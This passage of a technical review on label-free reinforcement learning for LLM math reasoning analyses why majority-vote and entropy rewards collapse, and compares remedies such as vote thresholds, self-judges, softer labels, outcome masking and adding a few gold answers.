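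Both held when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per update. The majority answers started with probabilities of only 7% to 15%. After 50 updates, the majority answer to each problem was still the same, and its probability had risen to between 98.5% and 99.8%.

In another experiment, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the answer stayed the same and the model became more confident in it. This is much the same confirmation bias that occurred in image classifiers.

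However, training on one problem also affected others. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each separately. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had got wrong before. The theorem can't explain this, because it covers each problem in isolation.

### Five rewards that rise and fall

He and colleagues then compared five label-free rewards on about 17,000 DAPO problems. Accuracy rose and later fell with all of them, as it had in image models, but the failures looked different:

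| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Average negative entropy per token | Repetitive text |

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average.

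The researchers also varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the number of responses. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

They describe collapse as inevitable, but their results don't support so strong a claim. A version of Qwen that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not collapse in the run they report, and neither did models trained on small sets of questions.

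### Why small datasets stay stable

To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues gave every model 600 updates of 32 questions each and varied only how many different questions there were:

| Different questions | Average uses of each | Did the model collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | No |
| 128 | 150 | No |
| 512 | 38 | Yes |
| 2,048 | 9 | Yes |
| 8,192 | 2 | Yes |
| 16,384 | 1 | Yes |

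When they repeated the smaller settings with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 questions and always did with 512.

Shafayat and colleagues had seen similar stability when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question, at which point the advantages are zero and the model stops changing. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the responses still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

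He and colleagues think that a small dataset changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) was 0.057 for the model trained on 32 questions and about twice that for the model trained on 512. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that soon stops learning also stays close to where it began.

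A model's answers can become stable and still be wrong. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions at least once in 16 attempts. After majority-vote training on these questions, it solved two of them on every attempt and the other 28 on none. Average accuracy per response hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%, but the model no longer solved at least five of the questions it had sometimes solved before.

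He and colleagues trained a model on 32 DAPO problems where a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes, so they expected the majority answer to be wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers used in training was correct. Surprisingly, the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC.

### Model Collapse Step

The starting model strongly affects how long majority-vote training works. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about 200. A version of Llama fine-tuned on example responses improved for a while before collapsing. The much stronger Qwen3-14B-Base declined only slightly in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%, below where it started.

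The Model Collapse Step, introduced by He and colleagues, measures this variation. It records when, during training on majority votes, fewer than 1% of a model's rewards match those that gold answers would give. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to reach this point also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold answers. The measure could therefore help developers choose a starting model.

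The collapse occurred after 14 to 195 updates with settings that speed it up. Testing all seven models this way took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training each of them on gold answers. The training needs no gold answers, but the measurement does because someone has to check the rewards, contrary to the paper's claim that the measure needs none. Counting how often different questions receive the same answer might detect some collapses without labels.

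### How errors add up in a batch

Wilson and colleagues argue that analyzing one question at a time misses most of what happens in training. Each update sums contributions from many questions and changes parameters they all share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, but many wrong labels could be harmful if they push the model in the same direction.

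To measure this, they computed the update from majority answers and the update from gold answers for the same responses. The two can differ in two ways:

- Shrinkage: the voted update moves less far in the direction of the gold update.
- Misdirection: the voted update also moves sideways, at right angles to the gold update.

Suppose the gold update moves the model 10 units north, and the voted update moves it 8 units north and 3 east. The shrinkage is 20% and the misdirection is 30%. Shrinkage mostly acts like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes where the model goes. The cosine of the angle between the updates is 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.3²), or 0.94, where 1 would mean the same direction.

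Errors that point in unrelated directions largely cancel. A hundred of them, each one unit long, add up to about 10 units, like the steps of a random walk, whereas a hundred in the same direction add up to 100 units.

Let B be the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. Let c be the average cosine between the gold contributions of two questions, and d the same for two errors. If errors and gold contributions are equally large, the misdirection R is given by

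R² = ε(1 + (εB − 1)d) / (1 + (B − 1)c)

For Qwen3-4B-Base, c was about 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. Even a small similarity matters in a large batch. The table uses this value for c and assumes that 30% of the majority answers are wrong:

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated (d = 0) | Misdirection if errors are as similar as gold contributions (d = 0.022) |
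|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors, but shared errors leave a floor of 0.30. The measured d was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

### The comparison on five models

Two updates based on gold answers to different questions also differ from each other, so a cosine below 1 does not by itself show that voting is worse. Wilson and colleagues split the questions into two halves and compared the gold update from one half with both updates from the other. They then estimated what the cosine between the voted and gold updates would be with an unlimited number of questions:

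| Model | Gold with gold | Voted with gold | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

Estimates can exceed 1 because of sampling error. On average, the voted and gold updates pointed the same way in all five models before training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the first batch contained 76 questions with a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. The researchers estimated that the voted update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions, because contributions from other questions outweighed the wrong label.

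These comparisons exclude questions where the responses were all right or all wrong, because gold answers then contribute nothing. This removed 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. Including them hardly changed the estimated cosine, but it raised the misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Voted training can still reward a wrong answer on a question the model never solves, so real batches contain more noise than the main comparison suggests.

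### Random errors and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues also started from gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and deliberately made some of them wrong. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they followed a rule based on length, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. The cosines are again estimates for unlimited questions:

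| Rewards | Share that are wrong | Cosine with the gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

When about 30% of the rewards were wrong, random flips left the update's direction intact, while flips based on length turned it slightly away from the gold update. If each reward flips with probability ε, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the gold update, as in the earlier calculation for STaR's imperfect filter. A 30% flip rate therefore reduces the average update to 40% of the gold update's size.

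Some label-free rewards resemble the length-based flips because they favour the same kind of response on every question. Intuitor's reward had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after the researchers removed the effect of length. Majority voting's errors were mostly specific to each question.

### Gold training still ends ahead

Rewarding matches with gold answers produced a better model than rewarding matches with majority answers, even though the updates were similar. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with each reward. After 20 updates, single-response accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority answers and by 26.2 with gold answers. The difference was larger when answers were chosen by a vote over 64 responses, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority answers and to 84.5% with gold answers.

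Training on majority votes did correct some wrong majority answers. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 updates. This is about three times as many as would change from drawing new samples alone. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap with gold training, so misdirection within each update probably isn't the cause. Errors may instead build up from one update to the next. Over nine updates, the average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold updates. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. Nine updates are too few to show whether this leads to collapse.

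### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

Both accounts accept that a vote can reinforce a wrong answer and that training on one question can improve answers to another. He and colleagues observed this transfer even when the training answers were wrong. The accounts focus on different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps, whereas He and colleagues kept training until models collapsed, which took from 14 to about 1,000 updates, depending on the model and settings.

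Early on, the model's mistakes differ from question to question, so training on majority votes works almost like training on gold labels. Once 1 becomes the majority answer to every question, the errors are no longer independent. The shared bias described by Ye and colleagues could explain how the first stage turns into the second, because an answer that wins slightly too often becomes more likely on every question. This explanation combines the two accounts, but no one has yet measured the change from start to finish.

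Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, and they recommend new and varied ones. But in He and colleagues' experiments, the model was stable after seeing 32 questions 600 times each and collapsed when most questions were new. Repetition may make individual mistakes permanent while protecting the model from a general collapse. Llama's results on AIME 2024 fit this explanation.

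A longer experiment could test whether shared errors cause the collapse by tracking how similar errors are across questions until a model collapses, using both small and large datasets. Shared errors are a likely cause if the similarity rises before accuracy falls. If the errors remain unrelated as accuracy falls, something else is responsible, such as the loss of variety in the model's responses. The experiment should include several model families, because both papers rely heavily on Qwen.

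### Gains from meaningless rewards

Qwen models can also improve with random or incorrect rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first showing this in 2025, with substantial gains for Qwen2.5-Math. An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from its votes.

Wu and colleagues examined three rewards of this kind: a random reward with an equal chance of 0 or 1, a reversed gold reward that credits only wrong answers, and a reward for agreeing with a majority answer known to be wrong. They attribute the gains to contamination, since the Qwen model could recite many of the test problems.

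Random rewards give no information about which responses are correct. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the cosine similarity between the resulting update and the gold update is near zero at every batch size. Any gain from training with random rewards must therefore come from some other effect of training.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that training activates memorised answers, and identifies network layers that it considers responsible. However, it treats every question that changes from wrong to right as one that leaked into the earlier training data, which would include any question the model had learned to solve.

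*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. Reinforcement learning usually clips large changes in probability, and with random rewards this clipping mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs. In response to the charge of contamination, the paper also notes that none of its training datasets is among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This only partly answers the objection, because Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns test problems, and the list may not cover everything in the pretraining text.

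Models can also score higher by learning to give their answers in a readable form. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on gold answers, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight updates, while the share of questions with a correct majority answer rose only from 34.4% to 34.8%. Majority-vote training also gives unreadable answers a reward of 0, so it probably produces some of the same improvement.

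A model is less likely to have memorized the answers to test questions published after its release. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on three competitions that met this condition. Average accuracy was 4.2% after training on gold answers and 2.2% after training on majority answers. On MATH-500, the figures were much closer in relative terms, at 75.1% and 71.0%. This suggests that older benchmarks make training on majority answers look better than it is. However, the scores on the new competitions are very low, and the comparison omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

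The same uncertainty applies to He and colleagues' experiment on 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong. The improvement on AIME 2024 and AMC could come from real transfer between questions, better formatting or an effect that almost any reward would produce. Training the same model on the same 32 questions with random rewards would help distinguish between these explanations.

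## Old remedies applied to label-free rewards

Most attempts since 2025 to prevent these failures resemble older methods for classifiers and parsers. If Wilson and colleagues are right that scattered errors largely cancel, a good remedy must stop the same error from spreading across questions, even if many individual labels stay wrong.

### Leaving doubtful questions unlabelled

FixMatch skipped any image that the network classified with a confidence below 0.95. *What If Consensus Lies?* applies a similar rule to votes, in a method called SCRL:

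1. Reward the majority answer only if its vote share is at least 37.5% and it leads the second answer by more than 12.5 percentage points.
2. Penalise an answer if its share is below 12.5% and the responses that give it have at least average entropy for that question.
3. Scale these rewards by vote share, and slightly favour responses with lower entropy.

In the earlier example, seven of 16 responses end in 12, five in the correct answer 15, and four in other numbers. The answer 12 leads by exactly 12.5 percentage points, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the small entropy term, if the four isolated answers all qualify for the penalty, their group-relative advantages are −1.73, and the responses ending in 12 or 15 all get +0.58. Ordinary majority voting would give the correct responses −0.88.

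The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on each test and removed parts of the method in turn:

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| SCRL, always rewarding the majority answer | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| SCRL without penalties | 1.2% | 37.7% |

Abstaining helped only on the harder test, where majorities are weak. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the gain of 4.5 points amounts to between one and two questions. The penalties helped on both tests, and their labels were almost always correct, because a rare answer to a hard question is nearly certain to be wrong.

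A strict filter can also leave too little to learn from. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the same model scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. The researchers think that equivalent forms of the correct answer split the vote, so the correct answer often missed the threshold. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, SCRL reached 41.6% on Minerva, while TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated.

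*Learning What to Practice* uses a ratio instead of a fixed lead. Its method, DiagEvo, extends R-Zero, in which a model trains on questions written by a copy of itself. The model answers each new question 12 times, and DiagEvo keeps the question if the majority answer's vote share falls within a middle range and is at least 1.6 times the runner-up's. This filter would also reject the example's seven-to-five split, which has a ratio of 1.4. Adding the ratio test raised Qwen3-8B's average on five mathematics tests from 70.9% to 72.3%.

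DiagEvo also keeps a memory of mistakes. A separate language model compares a response that agrees with the majority to one that disagrees, and records the cause of the difference, such as failing to check a solution against the original equation. Later questions target the recorded weaknesses. After five rounds, the researchers checked the majority answers to 200 questions against human-verified answers. Accuracy was 65% with neither the memory nor the ratio test, 72% with the memory alone and 75% with both.

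The memory marks a weakness as mastered once the model's answers to the relevant questions agree at least 70% of the time on average, so a consistent mistake can count as mastery. DiagEvo's average also fell to 71.4% by the seventh round. The researchers avoided this decline by using 600 labelled questions to choose the best round.

### Reworded questions and a slower teacher

Co-training used two descriptions of each example, so that one classifier could correct the other. *Co-rewarding* (2025) creates a second description by rewording the question. The model answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the target for responses to the other. *Self-Harmony* (2025) instead combines the votes on both versions into one label.

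Suppose the answer 12 beats 15 by seven votes to five on the original question but loses by two to eight on the reworded one. The combined vote picks 15. This helps if the wording caused the mistake, but a model that misunderstands the mathematics will probably make the same mistake on both versions. Blum and Mitchell's guarantee for co-training needed two views whose errors were unrelated, and one model answering two wordings of the same problem is far from meeting that condition.

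Other groups have found little benefit from the reworded questions. Ye and colleagues trained three models on MATH problems and averaged each model's scores on nine tests. Compared with majority voting, rewording raised the average from 32.6% to 34.7% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but slightly lowered it for the other two models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewording scored 2.0 and 5.7 points below TTRL on two Qwen3 models. In the November 2026 study of vote reliability by Wang and colleagues, rewording beat TTRL in only two of 30 combinations of model and test. All three groups were promoting rival methods and may have tuned rewording less carefully, but their results agree.

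A second version of Co-rewarding takes its labels from a slowly updated teacher, much like Mean Teacher. This should make collapse less rewarding, because a student that answers 1 to every question gets no reward on most of them while the teacher still gives varied answers. But the teacher eventually follows the student, so a lasting error ends up in the labels. A third version combines the teacher with reworded questions. The three comparisons above tested only rewording, so they don't show whether the teacher helps.

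The November 2026 study tested a simpler way to keep old labels. When all the responses to a question agree, the program stores them. If a later majority disagrees with the stored answer, it discards the new label and trains the model on the stored responses, whether or not their answer is correct. Without this step, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%.

### A judge inside the same model

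Self-training helped a strong parser once a reranker chose the trees. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, add a similar judge by training one model both to solve problems and to check solutions:

1. Sample 32 solutions and find the majority answer.
2. Have the model check up to eight of the solutions that give this answer. Drop the question unless more than half of the checks are positive.
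3. Train the model to call these solutions correct and to call a solution with the rarest answer incorrect, using equal numbers of checks.
4. When a check reports an error, have the model revise the solution, and reward revisions that match the majority answer.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its first attempt, before any revision:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
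| TTRL | 65.1% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| CoVerRL | 69.0% | 36.0% | 32.9% |
| CoVerRL, keeping every question | 67.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% |
| CoVerRL, without training the judge | 64.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

About half of the gain on MATH-500 remained when the researchers kept every question, so practice in checking and revising probably helped too.

The judge initially rejected about 22% of wrong solutions, and nearly 50% by the end of training. It rejected only about 5% of correct ones throughout. If 75% of the majority answers were right before filtering, a judge with the final rejection rates would raise this to 85%.

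Pan and colleagues compared the judge with a filter that dropped questions with a vote share below 10% or 20%. The filter improved the labels at first, but its advantage disappeared as training made the responses agree. The judge still rejected about 40% of wrong solutions with a vote share above 20%, which the filter would have let through.

This judge is much less independent than the parser's reranker, which was a separate model with its own features, trained on human-annotated trees. CoVerRL's judge shares all its parameters with the solver, and its training labels come from the solver's votes. A misconception can therefore lead the model to accept a faulty solution both as solver and as judge, and the third step then trains the judge to approve it. The judge can still catch some of these errors if it has learned to recognise similar mistakes on questions where the vote was right.

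The judge can also fail in the opposite direction. In a related method that did not balance the numbers of positive and negative checks, the judge learned to reject almost every solution, and the solver's accuracy collapsed too. That method also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

### Softer and finer labels

*Beyond Majority Voting* names confirmation bias as a weakness of TTRL and cites Arazo and colleagues' work on image classifiers. Its method, SCOPE, changes the vote in two ways.

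First, it weights each response by the model's confidence. It splits the response into steps at blank lines, averages the confidence of the tokens in each step, and then averages the results across steps, so a short step counts as much as a long one.

Second, it divides the responses into groups and gives each group its own target. Each target comes from a weighted vote over a random sample of all the responses, drawn with replacement. In the example with seven votes for 12 and five for 15, some samples will favour 15, so some groups will reward the correct answer. The combined effect resembles a soft pseudo-label, which keeps some probability on the runner-up. SCOPE automatically chooses the group size to balance agreement against variety among the targets.

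These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 47.1% | 27.4% |
| SCOPE | 52.7% | 31.0% |
| SCOPE without confidence weights | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| SCOPE without groups | 47.9% | 26.9% |

On AIME 2024, each change alone added less than a point, but together they added 5.6 points. The paper doesn't explain why the changes depend so strongly on each other, and with 30 questions per test, some of the difference may be chance. In Althoubi's 280 comparisons, weighting votes by confidence never did significantly better than counting them equally, which is another reason for doubt. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SCOPE raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 25.4% to 30.7%, so more than two-thirds were still wrong.

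The November 2026 study keeps a single label per question but makes the update more cautious when the vote is weak. TTRL does the reverse, giving each agreeing response a larger push when fewer responses agree. The newer method, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on pairs made of a response with the chosen answer and one with a different answer. Let ν be the current model's probability of preferring the first response, as DPO calculates it. Within each question, the weight of a pair is proportional to

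ν^(1/(βκ))

where κ is the vote share and β is a setting. Rusak and colleagues' noise-tolerant loss for image classifiers similarly multiplied each push by a power of the network's own probability.

Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.5, and β is 1. DPO pushes each pair by 1 − ν, or 0.2 and 0.5. With a unanimous vote, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the weighted average push is 0.32. With a vote share of 25%, the weights are 0.87 and 0.13, and the average is 0.24. The model that wrote the responses is also the reference for ν, so every pair starts at ν = 0.5 with equal weights. The vote share can therefore affect only the second and later updates on the same responses.

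Replacing the vote share with a constant reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The full method matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons, but this count includes four ties and two cases where every method collapsed. The researchers reported results for each model at the end of training, which is a fair test because people without labels can't use them to choose an earlier version.

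Weighting by vote share helps only with errors caused by chance in sampling. A wrong answer that wins almost every vote still gets nearly full weight.

### Keeping the reward away from the answer

Ye and colleagues designed outcome masking to prevent the collapse in which a model gives the same answer to every question. The final answer still determines the reward, but the update skips the tokens inside the answer box. Training can therefore raise the probability of those tokens only indirectly, through the reasoning that leads to them.

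Their full method, OM-GRPO, has two other parts. The reward is the answer's vote share instead of a fixed 1 or 0. The model also receives pairs of its own rationales and generates short answers to the original question, which count as extra votes and take much less computation than new rationales.

The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of mathematics, programming and other skills:

| Model | Majority vote | OM-GRPO without the mask | OM-GRPO | Gold answers |
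|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 34.2% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

The mask added only 0.5 to 1.1 points, but its effect on stability was much larger. It kept accuracy close to that of training on gold labels for ten passes through the data, whereas the collapse returned without it.

The clearest evidence for the explanation comes from partial masks. When the answer tokens received 25% of the usual update, training stayed stable. At 50%, accuracy gradually declined, and at 75%, it quickly collapsed.

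The mask also preserved rare solutions. After masked training on AIME 2024, the Llama model still solved seven of the 30 questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with two after majority-vote training.

Outcome masking has no close counterpart in the older work. A classifier outputs only a label, so masking the label would leave nothing to train. Tent comes nearest because it left the final layer fixed and changed only the internal signals reaching it.

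When the majority answer is wrong, training with the mask still reinforces the rationales that lead to it. Many rationales also state the answer just before the box, where the mask doesn't apply. Ye and colleagues found no sign that the collapse moved into the reasoning, but they tested masking only on models with up to seven billion parameters.

### Adding some gold answers back

The most dependable old remedy was to use some true labels throughout training. Arazo and colleagues, for example, put a minimum number of labelled images in every batch. Label-free training excludes true labels by definition, but several groups have tested the effect of adding some back.

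Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different amounts of labelled and unlabelled data. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 without answers, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 with gold answers | 39.4% |
| 1,000 with gold answers and 3,000 without, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| The same 4,000 questions, with TraPO | 42.6% |

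A thousand gold answers were worth more than 45,000 questions without answers, much as extra hand-labelled sentences had helped Steedman and colleagues' parser more than co-training. The simple mixture added only 0.6 points to training on the gold answers alone, so most of TraPO's advantage came from how it selected the unlabelled questions:

1. Train on the labelled questions alone for a while, and record how the success rate on each one changes.
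2. Over the same period, record how the vote share changes on each unlabelled question.
3. Train on the unlabelled questions whose curves most resemble the average labelled curve, together with the labelled ones.

For instance, if success on the labelled questions rises from 20% to 40% to 60%, an unlabelled question whose vote share rises from 30% to 50% to 70% is a close match (cosine similarity 0.997). One that stays at 90% matches less well (0.93). The test is indirect, because a wrong answer can also gain votes during training, and it will pass if it gains them at the usual rate.

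TraPO, using 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, outperformed training on gold answers to all 45,000 questions. The result is surprising, and it comes from the model that could reproduce much of MATH-500, one of the six tests, from memory. It should be repeated on a model without that problem.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which questions most need a gold answer. In their experiments, training Qwen3 models on majority answers improved accuracy and then caused a collapse. Removing the questions with wrong majority answers kept training stable, but identifying them requires a gold answer to every question. Providing gold answers for a limited number of randomly chosen questions did not prevent the collapse.

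They measured the value of a gold answer by how much it would change the advantages of a question's responses:

gap = √(Σ (A_gold − A_vote)²)

For the example with seven votes for 12 and five for the correct answer 15, the gap is 7.1. It would be 4.0 if none of the 16 responses were correct, and zero if the majority answer were right. Gold answers are therefore most useful where the model sometimes produces the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. Spending the budget on the questions with the largest gaps produced a larger improvement than any other selection rule the researchers tried. The chosen questions also worked well without any majority-labelled ones, so the gold answers probably accounted for much of the improvement.

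Calculating the gap requires the gold answer, so a practical method has to predict the gap. Their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers on the gold answers it has already collected, using the vote counts, the response lengths and the model's internal signals. It keeps the majority answer where it looks reliable, requests gold answers where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the other questions. With gold answers for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat TTRL and came much closer to the performance of fully supervised training.

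*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a separate classifier to tell a model's correct solutions from its wrong ones, using the model's attempts at a few problems with gold answers. The classifier then checks the model's solutions to unlabelled problems, and the model is fine-tuned on those the classifier accepts with high confidence. This classifier is closer to the parser's reranker than CoVerRL's judge is, because it is separate from the solver and learns from true labels.

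### The remedies compared

The results below come from different models and tests, so their sizes are not comparable between rows.

| Remedy | Older form | New form | Result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Confidence threshold | Minimum vote share and lead | 3.9% → 8.4% on AIME 2025 | Accepts confident mistakes and can leave too few labels |
| Requiring a clear winner | Confidence threshold | Minimum ratio between the top two answers | 70.9% → 72.3% on five mathematics tests | Accepts confident mistakes |
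| Second view | Co-training | Reworded questions | 2.1 points better than voting on one model, slightly worse on two | The same misconception can affect both wordings |
| Slow teacher | Mean Teacher | Labels from a slowly updated model | Not covered by the later comparisons | Lasting errors reach the teacher |
| Judge | Reranker | The model checks its own majority answers | 67.1% → 69.0% on MATH-500 | Misses about half of the wrong solutions |
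| Softer labels | Soft pseudo-labels | Weighted votes and separate targets for groups | 47.1% → 52.7% on AIME 2024 | Most labels were still wrong in one test |
| Reliability weighting | Noise-tolerant loss | Smaller updates after weak votes | 42.0% → 45.8% on AMC | Gives strong wrong majorities nearly full weight |
| Outcome masking | No close counterpart | No direct update to answer tokens | 34.2% → 35.2% on nine tests, without collapse | Still rewards reasoning that leads to a wrong majority |
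| Some true labels | Labelled examples in every batch | 1,000 gold answers and selected unlabelled questions | 42.6%, against 38.3% for the best label-free method | Someone has to supply the answers |
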